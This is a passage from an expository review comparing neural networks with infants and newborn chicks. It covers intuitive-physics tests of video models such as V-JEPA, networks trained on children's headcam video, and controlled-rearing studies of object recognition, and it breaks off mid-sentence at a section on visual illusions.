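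VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, did only slightly better than untrained networks. The language models had to answer a written question about which video was impossible, so their results are not directly comparable with V-JEPA's. Newer models may do better.

The results by principle come from a smaller V-JEPA. The table gives the principles on which it did significantly better than untrained networks.

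| Test set | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
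| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA showed no significant improvement on colour constancy, collision or solidity in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. The drawbridge experiment also relied on solidity. V-JEPA may have failed on InfLevel-lab because it had to remember an earlier event that showed what the objects were like, and it processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. The drawbridge hid the box for ten seconds, which is longer than V-JEPA could have held in memory. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions and other interactions may also be too rare in the training videos.

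Scores also vary between versions and evaluations. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) lists 89.4%, 73.0% and 59.9% on the three test sets for a V-JEPA the same size as the largest one. A version of its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 96.9% on IntPhys but only 53.0% on GRASP. High accuracy on IntPhys therefore does not reliably predict a network's accuracy on other tests of the same kind.

*IntPhys 2* (2025) introduced a harder test of permanence, immutability (objects keep their properties), continuity and solidity. Its simulated scenes look realistic, with changing shadows and sometimes a moving camera, and its main set has 506 pairs, according to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025). Most models scored about 50%, while people were almost perfect. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, report that V-JEPA models have also done much worse on this test than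 on the original IntPhys.

### Measuring surprise where the violation occurs

The usual surprise score averages over the whole image, so a network can get the right answer because of errors in an irrelevant part of the scene. Xu and Cai therefore marked where and when each violation became visible, and calculated a second score using only those parts of the video. They called the usual score global and the new one local.

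They first compared scores for a V-JEPA model early in its training on headcam video, using 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, the test set created for PLATO.

| | Global score right | Global score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local score right | 47 | 24 |
| Local score wrong | 19 | 60 |

The global and local scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. Of the 66 pairs that the global score counted as correct, 19 were not correct by the local score, which looks at the place where the violation occurred. The local score also counted as correct some pairs that the global score got wrong. Accuracy was 47% with the local score and 44% with the global one. Neither is clearly different from guessing, so this comparison is stronger evidence of a weakness in the measurement than of any knowledge of physics.

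In one pair, the local score was 0.069 but the global score was −0.017. Averaging over the whole predicted area can easily hide a small violation. For instance, if the violation covered 5% of the area, an average score of only −0.021 in the other 95% would produce that global score. Another pair had a slightly positive global score although its local score was −0.032.

Agreement between the scores does not indicate understanding either. It was about 89% before training, fell to 59% early in training and returned to 89% by the end, while accuracy on Physical Concepts stayed near 50%. The headcam-trained model's local scores grew on the pairs that both measures got right, but this can happen without the model getting more pairs right.

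For other networks, the local score changed the results on some principles. On continuity, a model trained on another headcam collection fell from about 80% to 54%, while the large V-JEPA trained on two million videos rose from about 68% to 73%. The large model's success on continuity therefore does not come only from irrelevant parts of the image. A low local score is harder to interpret, because V-JEPA combines information from across the video when it calculates features, so a violation in one place can affect the features elsewhere.

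### Predicting what will happen

Noticing a violation is easier than predicting an outcome. A network might register an unusual change without being able to tell whether a box near the edge of a table will fall. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 video generators pairs of almost identical pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, the box extended just far enough over the edge to fall in one picture, but not in the other. Each generator made a video from each picture, and two vision-language models judged what happened in it.

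A model had to get the outcomes for both pictures in a pair right, so guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%, and no model exceeded 5.3% on the simulated scenes. These scores are below chance because the models usually generated the same outcome for both pictures, which guarantees one error. They did this on 89% of the simulated pairs with clear outcomes. Guessing which way the outcome should change on the other 11% would give a score of about 5.5%.

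Luo and colleagues then moved objects by equal steps, only one of which crossed the boundary between two outcomes. A model that followed the physics should change its answer mainly at that step. The video generators changed their answers about as often at the other steps as at that one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words, changed its answer on 61% of steps across the boundary and 15% of the others, so the pictures contained enough information to tell the outcomes apart.

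The generators failed only partly because they had difficulty drawing the outcome. When the prompt included the correct outcome, the best model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. An AI agent that wrote code to measure the picture solved 93.3% of the realistic pairs, and adding a physics simulator did not help. So the generators' main problem was working out the relevant positions from the picture. Luo and colleagues did not test V-JEPA, which predicts features rather than generating videos, so their results do not contradict its scores on IntPhys.

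### Physical information inside video models

The Flip Test measures only what a model generates, but a network may contain information that does not appear in its output. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos using the activity of one layer at a time. For V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy jumped from about 50% to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network.

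The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, although Garrido and colleagues had found that VideoMAEv2's prediction errors barely distinguished the two kinds of video. A network that does poorly on a surprise test may therefore still have the relevant information. But the probes learned from labelled examples of violations, which makes their task easier, and their success does not show that the network uses the information when it predicts.

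Joseph and colleagues also asked whether the networks work like a physics simulator, which would store an object's direction of motion once and reuse it for different judgments. They found that direction was spread over dozens of dimensions and that the network represented it almost independently of whether an event was possible. When they disrupted how some units in the same part of the network processed nearby image regions, the network became worse at physical judgments but named photographs about as well as before. These networks seem to detect violations without the explicit variables that ADEPT uses, as an emergentist would expect. This is not evidence that people do the same, and psychologists still disagree about whether people use something like a simulator.

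### Passing the test and innate knowledge

Garrido and colleagues argue from V-JEPA's success that intuitive physics does not require built-in core knowledge. This is a reasonable conclusion about networks for some principles. V-JEPA has biases from its architecture and training objective, but none specifies that objects exist or move continuously. Its results undermine the argument that a general learner could not acquire expectations about object permanence from what it sees, and that these expectations must therefore be innate.

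These results do not show that infants acquire their expectations about physical events this way. Evolution could provide an expectation that can also be learned, and V-JEPA's training differs greatly from an infant's experience. Garrido and colleagues trained one version on only 128 hours of unique video, and it still scored above 70% on every IntPhys principle. But it went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video. Training on instructional videos produced the best results, while training on short clips of hand movements and similar actions left the network almost at chance.

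A network's failure is not good evidence for innate knowledge either, because the network may have failed because it has a short memory, saw too few collisions or lacks a body. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a learner may have to act on objects to understand how they interact. Researchers who want to know what is innate must therefore also control or record what the learner experiences, by training networks on children's headcam video or by raising chicks from birth so that they never see one object hide another.

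## Training networks on video recorded by children

A camera on a child's head records roughly what the child sees, so researchers can train a network on much the same input. If the network still generalizes differently from the child, either the child learns in a different way or the camera missed some of the child's experience. Training different networks on the same video helps separate these explanations, because only the learner changes. Training one network on different kinds of video shows how much the input matters.

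### SAYCam and BabyView

Most of this research uses two collections of headcam video, SAYCam and BabyView. For SAYCam, three children known as S, A and Y wore cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. According to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, SAYCam contains 472 hours of video: 194 from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y. BabyView is larger. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used a version with 868 hours from 34 children, most of them under three. That is about three months of experience at ten waking hours a day.

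Both collections leave out most of a child's life. S was awake for roughly 7,300 hours between the ages of 6 and 30 months, so S's recordings cover less than 3% of that time. BabyView's three months of video come from many different homes, so they do not match any one child's experience.

The cameras also do not record exactly where a child is looking. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, cite eye-tracking studies in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the headcam image. The centre is therefore a reasonable guess of where the child is looking, but an area that wide can contain several objects. SAYCam's cameras had a field of view of only 109 by 70 degrees, while a person's two eyes together cover about 200 by 135 degrees (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025, *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent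 Mapping?*).

Both collections lack touch and most information about the child's actions. BabyView includes motion sensor readings, which show how the head moved but not what the child was trying to do. Networks do have one advantage in studies of word learning, because they receive speech as written words, whereas infants have to find the words in a continuous stream of sound.

### Learning words from one child's video

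In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of S's video and the speech that went with it. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, explain the method. One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, v, and another turns an utterance into a list of the same length, u, by averaging the lists for its words. Training makes each frame's list similar to that of the utterance from the same moment and different from the others. For frame i, it minimizes

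−log [exp(v_i · u_i / τ) / Σ exp(v_i · u_j / τ)]

where the sum runs over all the utterances in the batch and τ controls how strongly small differences count. A matching term does the same for each utterance. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, while the rest of the scene varies, the list for "ball" should end up close to the lists for frames with balls in them. The part that processes images had already learned from S's video alone, without labels.

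In the test, the network received a word and had to pick the matching frame from four in S's recordings, so guessing would score 25%. It scored 61.6% on 22 categories of common objects and places. CLIP, which had learned from far more images and text, scored only 66.7%, so some frames were probably hard to label. Vong and colleagues also tested the network on pictures from outside the recordings, covering 64 categories, and its performance was modest.

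To find out whether the result depended on S, Vong and Lake automatically transcribed the speech in all three children's recordings and trained separate networks for each child. On frames from 41 categories that all three children had encountered, the best networks scored 51% for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A. Vong and Lake suggest that A's network did worse because A's parents often talked to each other about things not in view.

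The networks had not simply memorized the test frames. On the original 22 categories, a network trained on S's other videos scored 57.1%, almost the same as the 56.9% for a network trained on the videos that supplied the frames. Training on all of S's videos, about 3.5 times as much data as in the original study, raised accuracy only to 63.2%. These results show that a network can learn many common nouns without a built-in shape bias or a rule that each object has one name, but they do not show that children learn nouns this way.

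### Generalizing beyond the child's home

A harder test gave much worse results. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two kinds of network on BabyView. One matched images with speech, much as Vong and colleagues' network did, and the other learned to generate the speech from the image. The test, Machine-DevBench, has about 3,700 trials on nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions. It uses common and rare words from the network's own training data, with realistic and cartoon pictures. Guessing would score 50%.

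Since the tests have different chance levels, the last column of the table gives (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). This is the share of questions a learner would have to know the answers to, if it guessed the rest, to reach its accuracy.

| Training data | Test | Chance | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, 61 hours | 22 categories, S's frames | 25% | 61.6% | 49% |
| S, all recordings | 41 categories, S's frames | 25% | 51% | 35% |
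| Y, all recordings | 41 categories, Y's frames | 25% | 49% | 32% |
| A, all recordings | 41 categories, A's frames | 25% | 43% | 24% |
| BabyView, matching network | Machine-DevBench | 50% | 53.6% | 7% |
| BabyView, generating network | Machine-DevBench | 50% | 50.5% | 1% |
| Captioned pictures, matching network | Machine-DevBench | 50% | 66.5% | 33% |
| Captioned pictures, generating network | Machine-DevBench | 50% | 61.9% | 24% |

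The matching network got just 53.4% on nouns and adjectives, so grammar is not the only reason for the low BabyView scores. The pictures probably matter more. Vong and Lake tested each network on frames from the same home as its training video, while Machine-DevBench uses new pictures in unfamiliar styles. Infants can cope with some of this change. Ramirez and colleagues cite experiments in which infants aged 6 to 12 months looked at the right picture when they heard a familiar word, even if they had never seen the particular object.

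Lin and colleagues blame the weak connection between what people say and what the camera shows. They used CLIP to measure how similar each utterance was to the image from the same moment, and compared these similarities with those of randomly paired utterances and images. The resulting score is 0 if the two sets of similarities have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. It was 0.012 for BabyView, 0.193 for instructional videos and 0.916 for the captioned pictures.

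To test the effect of this connection, they shuffled some of the captions and trained new networks. With three-quarters of the captions shuffled, the generating network fell to 50.9%, about chance, but the matching network still scored 61.2%. Mismatched speech therefore cannot fully explain the matching network's poor result on BabyView. The captions that remained in place were full descriptions of clear pictures, whereas utterances in BabyView average five words and often go with blurred or cluttered frames. A child could also use a speaker's gaze or pointing to work out what a word refers to. Lin and colleagues list this among the abilities these networks lack.

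### Learning to see from headcam video

Networks have similar difficulty when they learn from the images alone. Aw and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learned much less from video recorded by children than from curated collections such as ImageNet. They suggest that camera movement, blur, hidden objects and the small number of places in the video may be responsible.

They found the same gap when they measured how well a network's features predict brain responses to pictures in people and monkeys. When V-JEPA 2 was trained on BabyView instead of its usual data, its predictions for the higher visual areas were 10.4% worse on average. However, its usual data contain far more video, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of curation from that of quantity.

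The training method makes a large difference even when the video is the same. Shi and colleagues compared networks trained only on S's recordings. One was trained with DINO, which learns to give different views of an image similar features, and another with VideoMAEv2, which learns to predict pixels. Both were vision transformers of the same size. A simple classifier trained on each network's features recognized 73% of objects in S's frames with DINO and 59% with VideoMAEv2. On videos of toys from a different collection, the scores were 81% and 33%. When a single network fails to learn something from headcam video, that is therefore weak evidence that the video lacks the necessary information.

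A child's view may have useful properties that curated image collections lack. In a diary study that Ramirez and colleagues describe, most of one infant's experience of "ducks" came from a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. To see whether this was typical, they examined 11,549 headcam images from 87 mealtimes of 14 infants. For eight categories, including cups, spoons and chairs, the object an infant saw most often made up an average of 48% of that infant's experience of the category, and the top three made up 78%. But the images of a single cup varied greatly with its position, the lighting and what was in front of it.

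They then trained three networks on small sets of labelled images of animal faces or computer-generated objects. Some sets contained many views of a few individuals and fewer views of the rest, while others sampled all the individuals equally. Networks trained on the uneven sets were slightly better at recognizing new individuals in every comparison. This is surprising because variety usually helps generalization. It suggests that some of children's apparent learning efficiency could come from the structure of their input, but the experiment did not use headcam images. Repeated views alone also cannot be enough, because networks trained on headcam video receive them too.

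Headcam video is also much sharper than a young infant's vision. Newborns see blurred images with little colour, and their sharpness of vision and colour vision improve during the first year. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, imitated this development with about 35,000 frames from S's video. They reduced the blur and increased the colour in stages during the first 30% of training, then used ordinary training images. Throughout training, the network also learned to give neighbouring frames similar features.

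They tested four combinations of training method and architecture. Compared with standard training, the staged version improved recognition of objects in S's video by 0.5 to 8.1 percentage points. It also did better than a version that mixed the stages, so the order seems to matter. The results on other images were less consistent. Standard training gave higher accuracy on ImageNet in two of the four combinations, and in one the network with standard training recognized 54% of silhouettes, compared with 41% for the staged version.

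On cue-conflict images from three categories, the staged networks scored between 19% and 45% for shape bias, far below people's 95.9% on the full set. Cai and colleagues' description of this bias as human-like is therefore too strong. The experiment also applies a newborn's eyesight to an older child's surroundings, because S was already six months old when the recordings began.

### The Zero-shot World Model

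Aw and colleagues tried to close the gap with a different learner. Their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) trains on pairs of video frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. It divides each frame into 1,024 patches, receives all of the first frame but only 10% of the second, and predicts the missing pixels. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels. The few visible patches in the second frame do not show what most objects look like, so the network has to take their appearance from the first frame. The visible patches mainly provide information about how the objects and the camera have moved.

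"Zero-shot" means that the network performs a task without training on examples of it. The researchers make a small change to the network's input and see how its prediction changes. To track a point, they add a white dot to it in the first frame and run the network with and without the dot. The point has moved to where the two predictions differ most. If the dot is 100 pixels from the left edge and the largest difference is at 112, the point has moved 12 pixels to the right. The same procedure estimates depth from two images taken from side-by-side positions, because nearer points shift more between them.

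The researchers find an object by taking a single image and shifting one patch of the object in the input for the second frame. They keep the corners of the image fixed to indicate that the camera has not moved. If the patch is part of a mug, the network should predict that the rest of the mug moves with it and the table stays still. The researchers treat the pixels that move in the prediction as the object. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

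After training on BabyView, ZWM judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its outlines of objects were about as accurate as those of several networks trained on human-drawn outlines. In a physics test, it received an image of a hand and one or two objects, along with the hand's next position, and predicted the rest of the scene. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than to the starting image. ZWM scored nearly 100% on almost all types of event, which included one object pushing another and an object falling when its support moved away. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most of the tasks.

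ZWM's success depends partly on structure that the researchers supplied. It performed much worse when they hid 45% of each frame instead, even though the total number of visible patches was the same. The way they extracted the answers also mattered. ZWM was worse than DINOv3 at finding objects when they used the standard method for such networks, which compares the features of different patches.

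The procedure for finding objects also assumes that an object is whatever moves together, which is close to one of the principles that core knowledge theorists consider innate. The network learns which pixels will move together, but it does not learn that moving together makes them an object. Aw and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that evolution could provide such procedures while experience provides the content. Their results are therefore evidence against the need for a large stock of innate knowledge, but not against simpler innate structure.

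### V-JEPA on SAYCam and IntPhys 2

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It reports that after V-JEPA was trained on SAYCam, its surprise scores were right for 50% of the pairs in IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. People scored 96%.

The headcam video was probably not the main problem. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, over 3,000 times as much, scored only 52%. The V-JEPA that Garrido and colleagues trained on 128 hours of instructional video had done well on the original IntPhys but scored 54% on this test. Because networks with such different training all scored close to chance, the test cannot show whether a child's video is better or worse than other video.

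ZWM's success does not contradict this result, because the networks and the tests are different. ZWM's physics test uses only two frames, and the objects are visible at the start. In IntPhys 2, a network may have to remember an object while something hides it and the camera moves. Aw and colleagues left object permanence out of their test because a failure could come from a short memory instead of a poor understanding of physics. ZWM processes only two frames at a time, so it cannot track an object that stays hidden for several seconds. Neither study shows a network learning object permanence from headcam video.

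Aw and colleagues made a more informative comparison by training two models, V-JEPA 2 and ZWM, on the same BabyView video. ZWM scored nearly 100% on their physics test. V-JEPA 2 scored nearly 100% on most types of event after its usual training but did worse after training on BabyView. The video therefore contained enough information for this test, but V-JEPA 2 failed to extract it. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers scored V-JEPA 2 on predicted features and ZWM on predicted pixels. They also trained V-JEPA 2 with its default settings, which may not suit such a small dataset.

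### Counting a network's experience

The 868 hours of video in BabyView are the amount of distinct video a network received, which can differ from the amount it processed during training. ZWM trained for 200,000 steps with 512 pairs of frames per step, or about 102 million pairs. Aw and colleagues count each pair as one frame of video at 30 frames per second, which gives about 950 hours. That is 1.1 passes through BabyView, or about seven passes through the 132 hours from one child. Counting both frames in each pair would double the total.

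Other networks repeat their data far more often. Vong and Lake allowed up to 100 passes. For 61 hours of video, that could amount to 6,100 hours, equal to most of S's waking hours between the ages of 6 and 30 months, although each pass used only one frame per utterance. Garrido and colleagues' network is an extreme case, with about 2,000 passes.

To show that a child's input contains enough information to learn something, researchers need to count only the distinct video, however often the network sees it. They should also count the repeats if they claim that a network learns as efficiently as a child, because a child sees each moment only once. Children may replay some experiences in memory, but nobody knows how many extra passes this is equivalent to.

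The fairest test is to train a network on a single pass through the video, in the order the child experienced the events. Aw and colleagues did this with the 132 hours from one child, shuffling clips only within periods of five minutes, thirty minutes or a day. ZWM performed about as well as before, so its results do not depend on seeing the same clips many times.

An assessment of these results should also account for help from outside the recordings. Cai and colleagues and Shi and colleagues measured recognition with classifiers trained on labelled images. Vong and Lake used CLIP, a network trained on web images, to select the examples that determined when to stop training. ZWM needed no labels for its tasks, but it relied on procedures the researchers designed for each one.

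## Raising chicks and networks on the same visual experience

Headcam video leaves out most of what a child sees. To know everything a learner has seen, researchers use controlled rearing, in which they raise a newborn animal and control all of its visual experience. Chicks suit this method because they can walk on their first day and need no parental care, as Lee, Pak and Wood (2021) point out in *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*. A chick can therefore live alone in a chamber from the moment it first sees anything. Researchers can build a virtual copy of the chamber and train a network on the views inside it.

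### Recognizing one object from new viewpoints

Chicks also imprint. Soon after hatching, they become attached to an object they see, normally their mother, and stay close to it. An experimenter can therefore test what a chick recognizes, without training it, by recording which of two objects it approaches.

*Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* (Wood, 2013) used imprinting to test whether chicks recognize an object from angles they have never seen. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each in its own white chamber with a screen at each end. For a week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. By the end of the week, the period in which chicks can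 imprint was over.

In the second week, each chick had a 20-minute trial every hour, with its own object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. The chick's own object appeared from 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new, with 14 trials for each. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the angles at which the chick had seen its own object in the first week (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*). On most trials, the unfamiliar object was therefore closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen before, so a chick that only matched images would have chosen it.

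Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) report in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* that the chicks scored 79% when their object appeared from familiar viewpoints and 69% from new ones. Wood concluded that the newborn brain has built-in mechanisms for recognizing objects across changes of view.

Chicks can learn from even less variety. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) found that chicks could recognize an object from new viewpoints after seeing only three images of it, taken 15 degrees apart. However, a chick walks around and turns its head, so three images on a screen produce a great many different images in its eyes.

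### Rebuilding the chamber in a game engine

Pandey, Lee and colleagues copied Wood's chamber in Unity, a video game engine, and added a simulated body with a camera on its head. The body repeatedly moved to a random place while looking at the object, then turned its head in all directions for about ten seconds. The researchers recorded 80,000 small images for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised chicks (two objects, each shown from two ranges of viewpoints).

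They then trained networks with random starting weights on the images from a single condition. This restriction is essential for testing the networks on new views. In their earlier study, Lee, Pak and Wood had trained networks on both objects from all 12 ranges of viewpoints, so those networks had already seen every view in the test.

Chicks receive no labels, so the training had to be self-supervised. One method, SimCLR, uses data augmentation to make two altered copies of an image and trains the network to give both copies similar embeddings. The designer thereby decides in advance that blur and colour should not matter. A chick has no such help, but it does see events in order. Pandey, Lee and colleagues therefore also trained networks to give neighbouring frames similar embeddings. For the frame at time t, this method minimizes

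−log { [exp(s(t, t+1)/τ) + exp(s(t, t+2)/τ)] / Σ exp(s(t, k)/τ) }

where s(t, k) is the similarity between the embeddings of frames t and k, the sum runs over the other frames in the batch, and τ has the same role as in the formula for matching frames with speech. The recording has ten frames per second and the object turns by 20 degrees per second, so frames t and t+2 show it from angles about 4 degrees apart. The network learns to treat such small changes as unimportant, and the researchers wanted to know whether this would carry over to much larger ones.

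Chicks seem to depend on the order of events too. Pandey, Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which chicks raised with an object that moved too quickly or too jerkily failed to recognize it from new viewpoints.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A trained network produces embeddings and cannot approach an object as a chick can, so the researchers tested it by fixing its weights and training a simple classifier on its embeddings to tell the two objects apart. They gave the classifier labelled images of both objects from 11 viewpoint ranges and tested it on the twelfth.

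With this help, five kinds of self-supervised convolutional network scored between 68.5% and 82.6%. The table shows how much some of the networks gained from training.

| Convolutional network | Training method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | Neighbouring frames | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | Altered copies (SimCLR) | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | Altered copies (SimCLR) | 76.1% | 80.3% |

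The four-layer network gives the clearest evidence of learning, because it scored near chance before training. The 34-layer network could hardly have needed training on views from the chamber, since its architecture and the classifier were enough to score 76.1%, higher than the chicks' score on new viewpoints.

More images helped some networks but not others. The ten-layer SimCLR network improved until it had about 20,000 images, while an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and rebuild it, did not improve with more data. Varied views therefore help only if the training objective rewards the network for relating them.

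Vision transformers are a harder test of whether general learning is enough, because they lack the convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained transformers of four sizes on neighbouring frames from the simulated chamber. With the classifier trained on 11 ranges of viewpoints, all four did about as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest did worse than the others. A convolutional network trained the same way scored 7.3% higher. Accuracy rose as training images increased from zero to 80,000, and the larger transformers did not need more images than the smaller ones.

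The networks also did worse on the same viewpoints as the chicks. Pandey, Lee and colleagues correlated each network's accuracy on the 12 ranges of viewpoints with the chicks' average accuracy. For every network trained on neighbouring frames except the smallest transformer, this correlation was at least as high as a typical chick's. However, any learner should recognize an object more easily from a view that resembles the ones it trained on.

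### The classifier's contribution

A network's classifier learned from labelled images of both objects, while the chicks had no labels and saw the unfamiliar object only during the test. This was true even when the classifier learned from a single range of viewpoints. In that version, networks still scored above chance, and the transformers did about as well as the chicks.

Another result suggests that the classifier accounted for much of the networks' success. Pandey, Lee and colleagues trained 11 kinds of network on video from cameras worn by adults instead of images from the chamber. Seven did better than their chamber-trained versions, two did worse and two showed no clear difference. None had seen the imprinted object before the classifier was added. The score therefore measures whether a network's features are good enough to separate the two objects, not whether the network remembers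 one of them. A chick has to remember its object to choose correctly.

Pandey, Wood and Wood devised a fairer test without labels. They added a decoder to a trained transformer, and the decoder learned to rebuild images of the imprinted object from the transformer's output. They gave the combined network an image of each object and counted the one it rebuilt more accurately as its choice. It chose the imprinted object 62.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The chicks averaged about 70% over all 12 ranges of viewpoints. In the 2024 study, a convolutional network and three of four transformers also rebuilt the imprinted object more accurately, while the largest transformer showed no significant difference. These results confirm that networks can learn something about the object without labels, but not that they learn as much as a chick.

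Labels used to train the network itself made less difference. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood tested a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and it scored only 4.9 percentage points higher than the chicks when its classifier learned from one range of viewpoints. SimCLR networks trained in the chamber did about as well as the chicks.

### Comparing the amount of data

Pandey, Wood and Wood concluded that transformers do not need more data than newborn visual systems. They used the rhythm of the brain's electrical activity to estimate that it learns from about ten images a second. A newborn that sleeps half the time would then receive about 430,000 images a day, or three million in a week. At that rate, it would receive as many images as the networks did, 80,000, in just over two waking hours.

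But the networks went through those images 100 times, so they processed eight million, which by the same estimate is more than a chick would receive in its whole first week. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a chamber with one object contains enough information for this task. It is weak evidence that networks learn as quickly as chicks, particularly since nobody knows how much of the week the chicks needed.

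### Agents that move through the chamber

The networks described so far learned from a recording, whereas a chick decides where to go and what to look at. Pak and colleagues proposed a "newborn embodied Turing test", in which a machine controls its own movements in a copy of an animal's environment and passes if it ends up behaving like the animal. The test needs no classifier, because researchers can measure where the machine goes, as they do with chicks.

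The researchers placed 312 agents in the simulated chamber. Each had a small convolutional network for vision and learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's actions to increase a reward. One of three programs rewarded each agent for seeing unfamiliar or unpredictable images.

| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time near the imprinted object rather than a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
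| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognized the object from new viewpoints | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like the images from their training. The 5% that succeeded may have done so by chance, as a few per cent would if the researchers used the usual significance threshold of 0.05 for each agent.

The reward probably explains part of the gap. Imprinting makes a chick approach what is familiar, while these agents received rewards for novelty. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) instead gave agents more reward when the imprinted object filled more of their view, and nearly all the agents learned to approach it.

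This study also used a different test. In the original experiment, chicks spent five days with one object turning in front of one background picture, and then chose between that object and a new one on various backgrounds. The chicks recognized their object whether the background was familiar or new, but none of the agents did. When both objects appeared on the familiar background, or both on new ones, the basic agents chose at random.

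Garimella and colleagues tried larger networks, a short-term memory, a camera that responded only to changes in brightness, and ten times as much training. They also gave agents vision networks already trained on large collections of images, including DINOv2 and Segment Anything, which is designed to outline objects. The agents still failed. Parts of some of these networks responded to the object separately from its background, but the agents didn't learn to use that information.

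One likely reason the agents didn't learn about the object is that they didn't need to. The object and its background always appeared together during training, so an agent earned the same reward for approaching either one. A chick in the same situation still learned about the object, which suggests that it has a bias the agents lacked. Garimella and colleagues propose that newborn brains use motion to separate objects from backgrounds, a simple tendency that would direct learning towards whatever moves.

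### Built-in knowledge in chicks

Wood also co-wrote the 2024 study, which revised his earlier conclusion. He and his colleagues now argue that the newborn brain has general machinery for learning from events over time, and that this is enough to explain how the chicks recognized objects from new viewpoints. The International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*, by researchers from the same laboratory, goes further and proposes that core mental skills can develop without innate primitives to guide them.

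The results do not support such a broad claim. As with V-JEPA and infants, the networks' success removes an argument for built-in knowledge of objects but does not show that chicks lack it. The agents' failure with backgrounds also leaves open whether chicks need a built-in way to pick out objects.

Object permanence provides more direct evidence of what chicks know before they see anything. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) showed chicks thousands of events that contradicted object permanence, but the chicks still behaved as if hidden objects persist. A learner that only adapted to what it saw should have lost this expectation or never acquired it, so the researchers concluded that object permanence develops before hatching. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that chicks learn everything they know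 about objects from what they see.

Development before hatching can still involve learning. Pandey, Lee and colleagues note that the eye produces waves of activity before it receives any light, and that these waves could train the visual system. The networks in their experiments started from random weights, without any such training. Training them first on simulated waves would make the comparison with newly hatched chicks fairer.

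Tests that chicks fail are also useful, because a network could pass an easy test without learning as a chick does. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with line drawings of objects still performed at chance after more than 100 hours. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* applies this test to networks. A network that learned to recognize objects just as well from line drawings would be a poor model of a chick, even if it matched the chicks in Wood's original experiment.

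Pandey, Lee and colleagues argue that these results can be applied to human infants because birds and mammals have similar brain circuits for processing what they see. But a chick has to recognize and follow its mother almost as soon as it hatches, while a human infant cannot crawl for months. Evolution may therefore have given chicks abilities that infants have time to learn.

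## Testing networks with visual illusions and perceptual grouping

Visual illusions give researchers some access to how a scene looks to a person. In an illusion, most people misperceive the picture in the same way. If the error leans towards what is usual in natural scenes, it suggests a perceptual prior, an expectation about scenes that affects how a person interprets each new image. (Memory errors in serial reproduction reveal priors in much the same way.) A network that makes the same error without having learned it from people may have acquired a similar prior from its training images.

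### How an illusion can reveal a prior

In simultaneous brightness contrast, two identical grey patches lie on different backgrounds, and the patch on the dark background looks lighter. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on two things:

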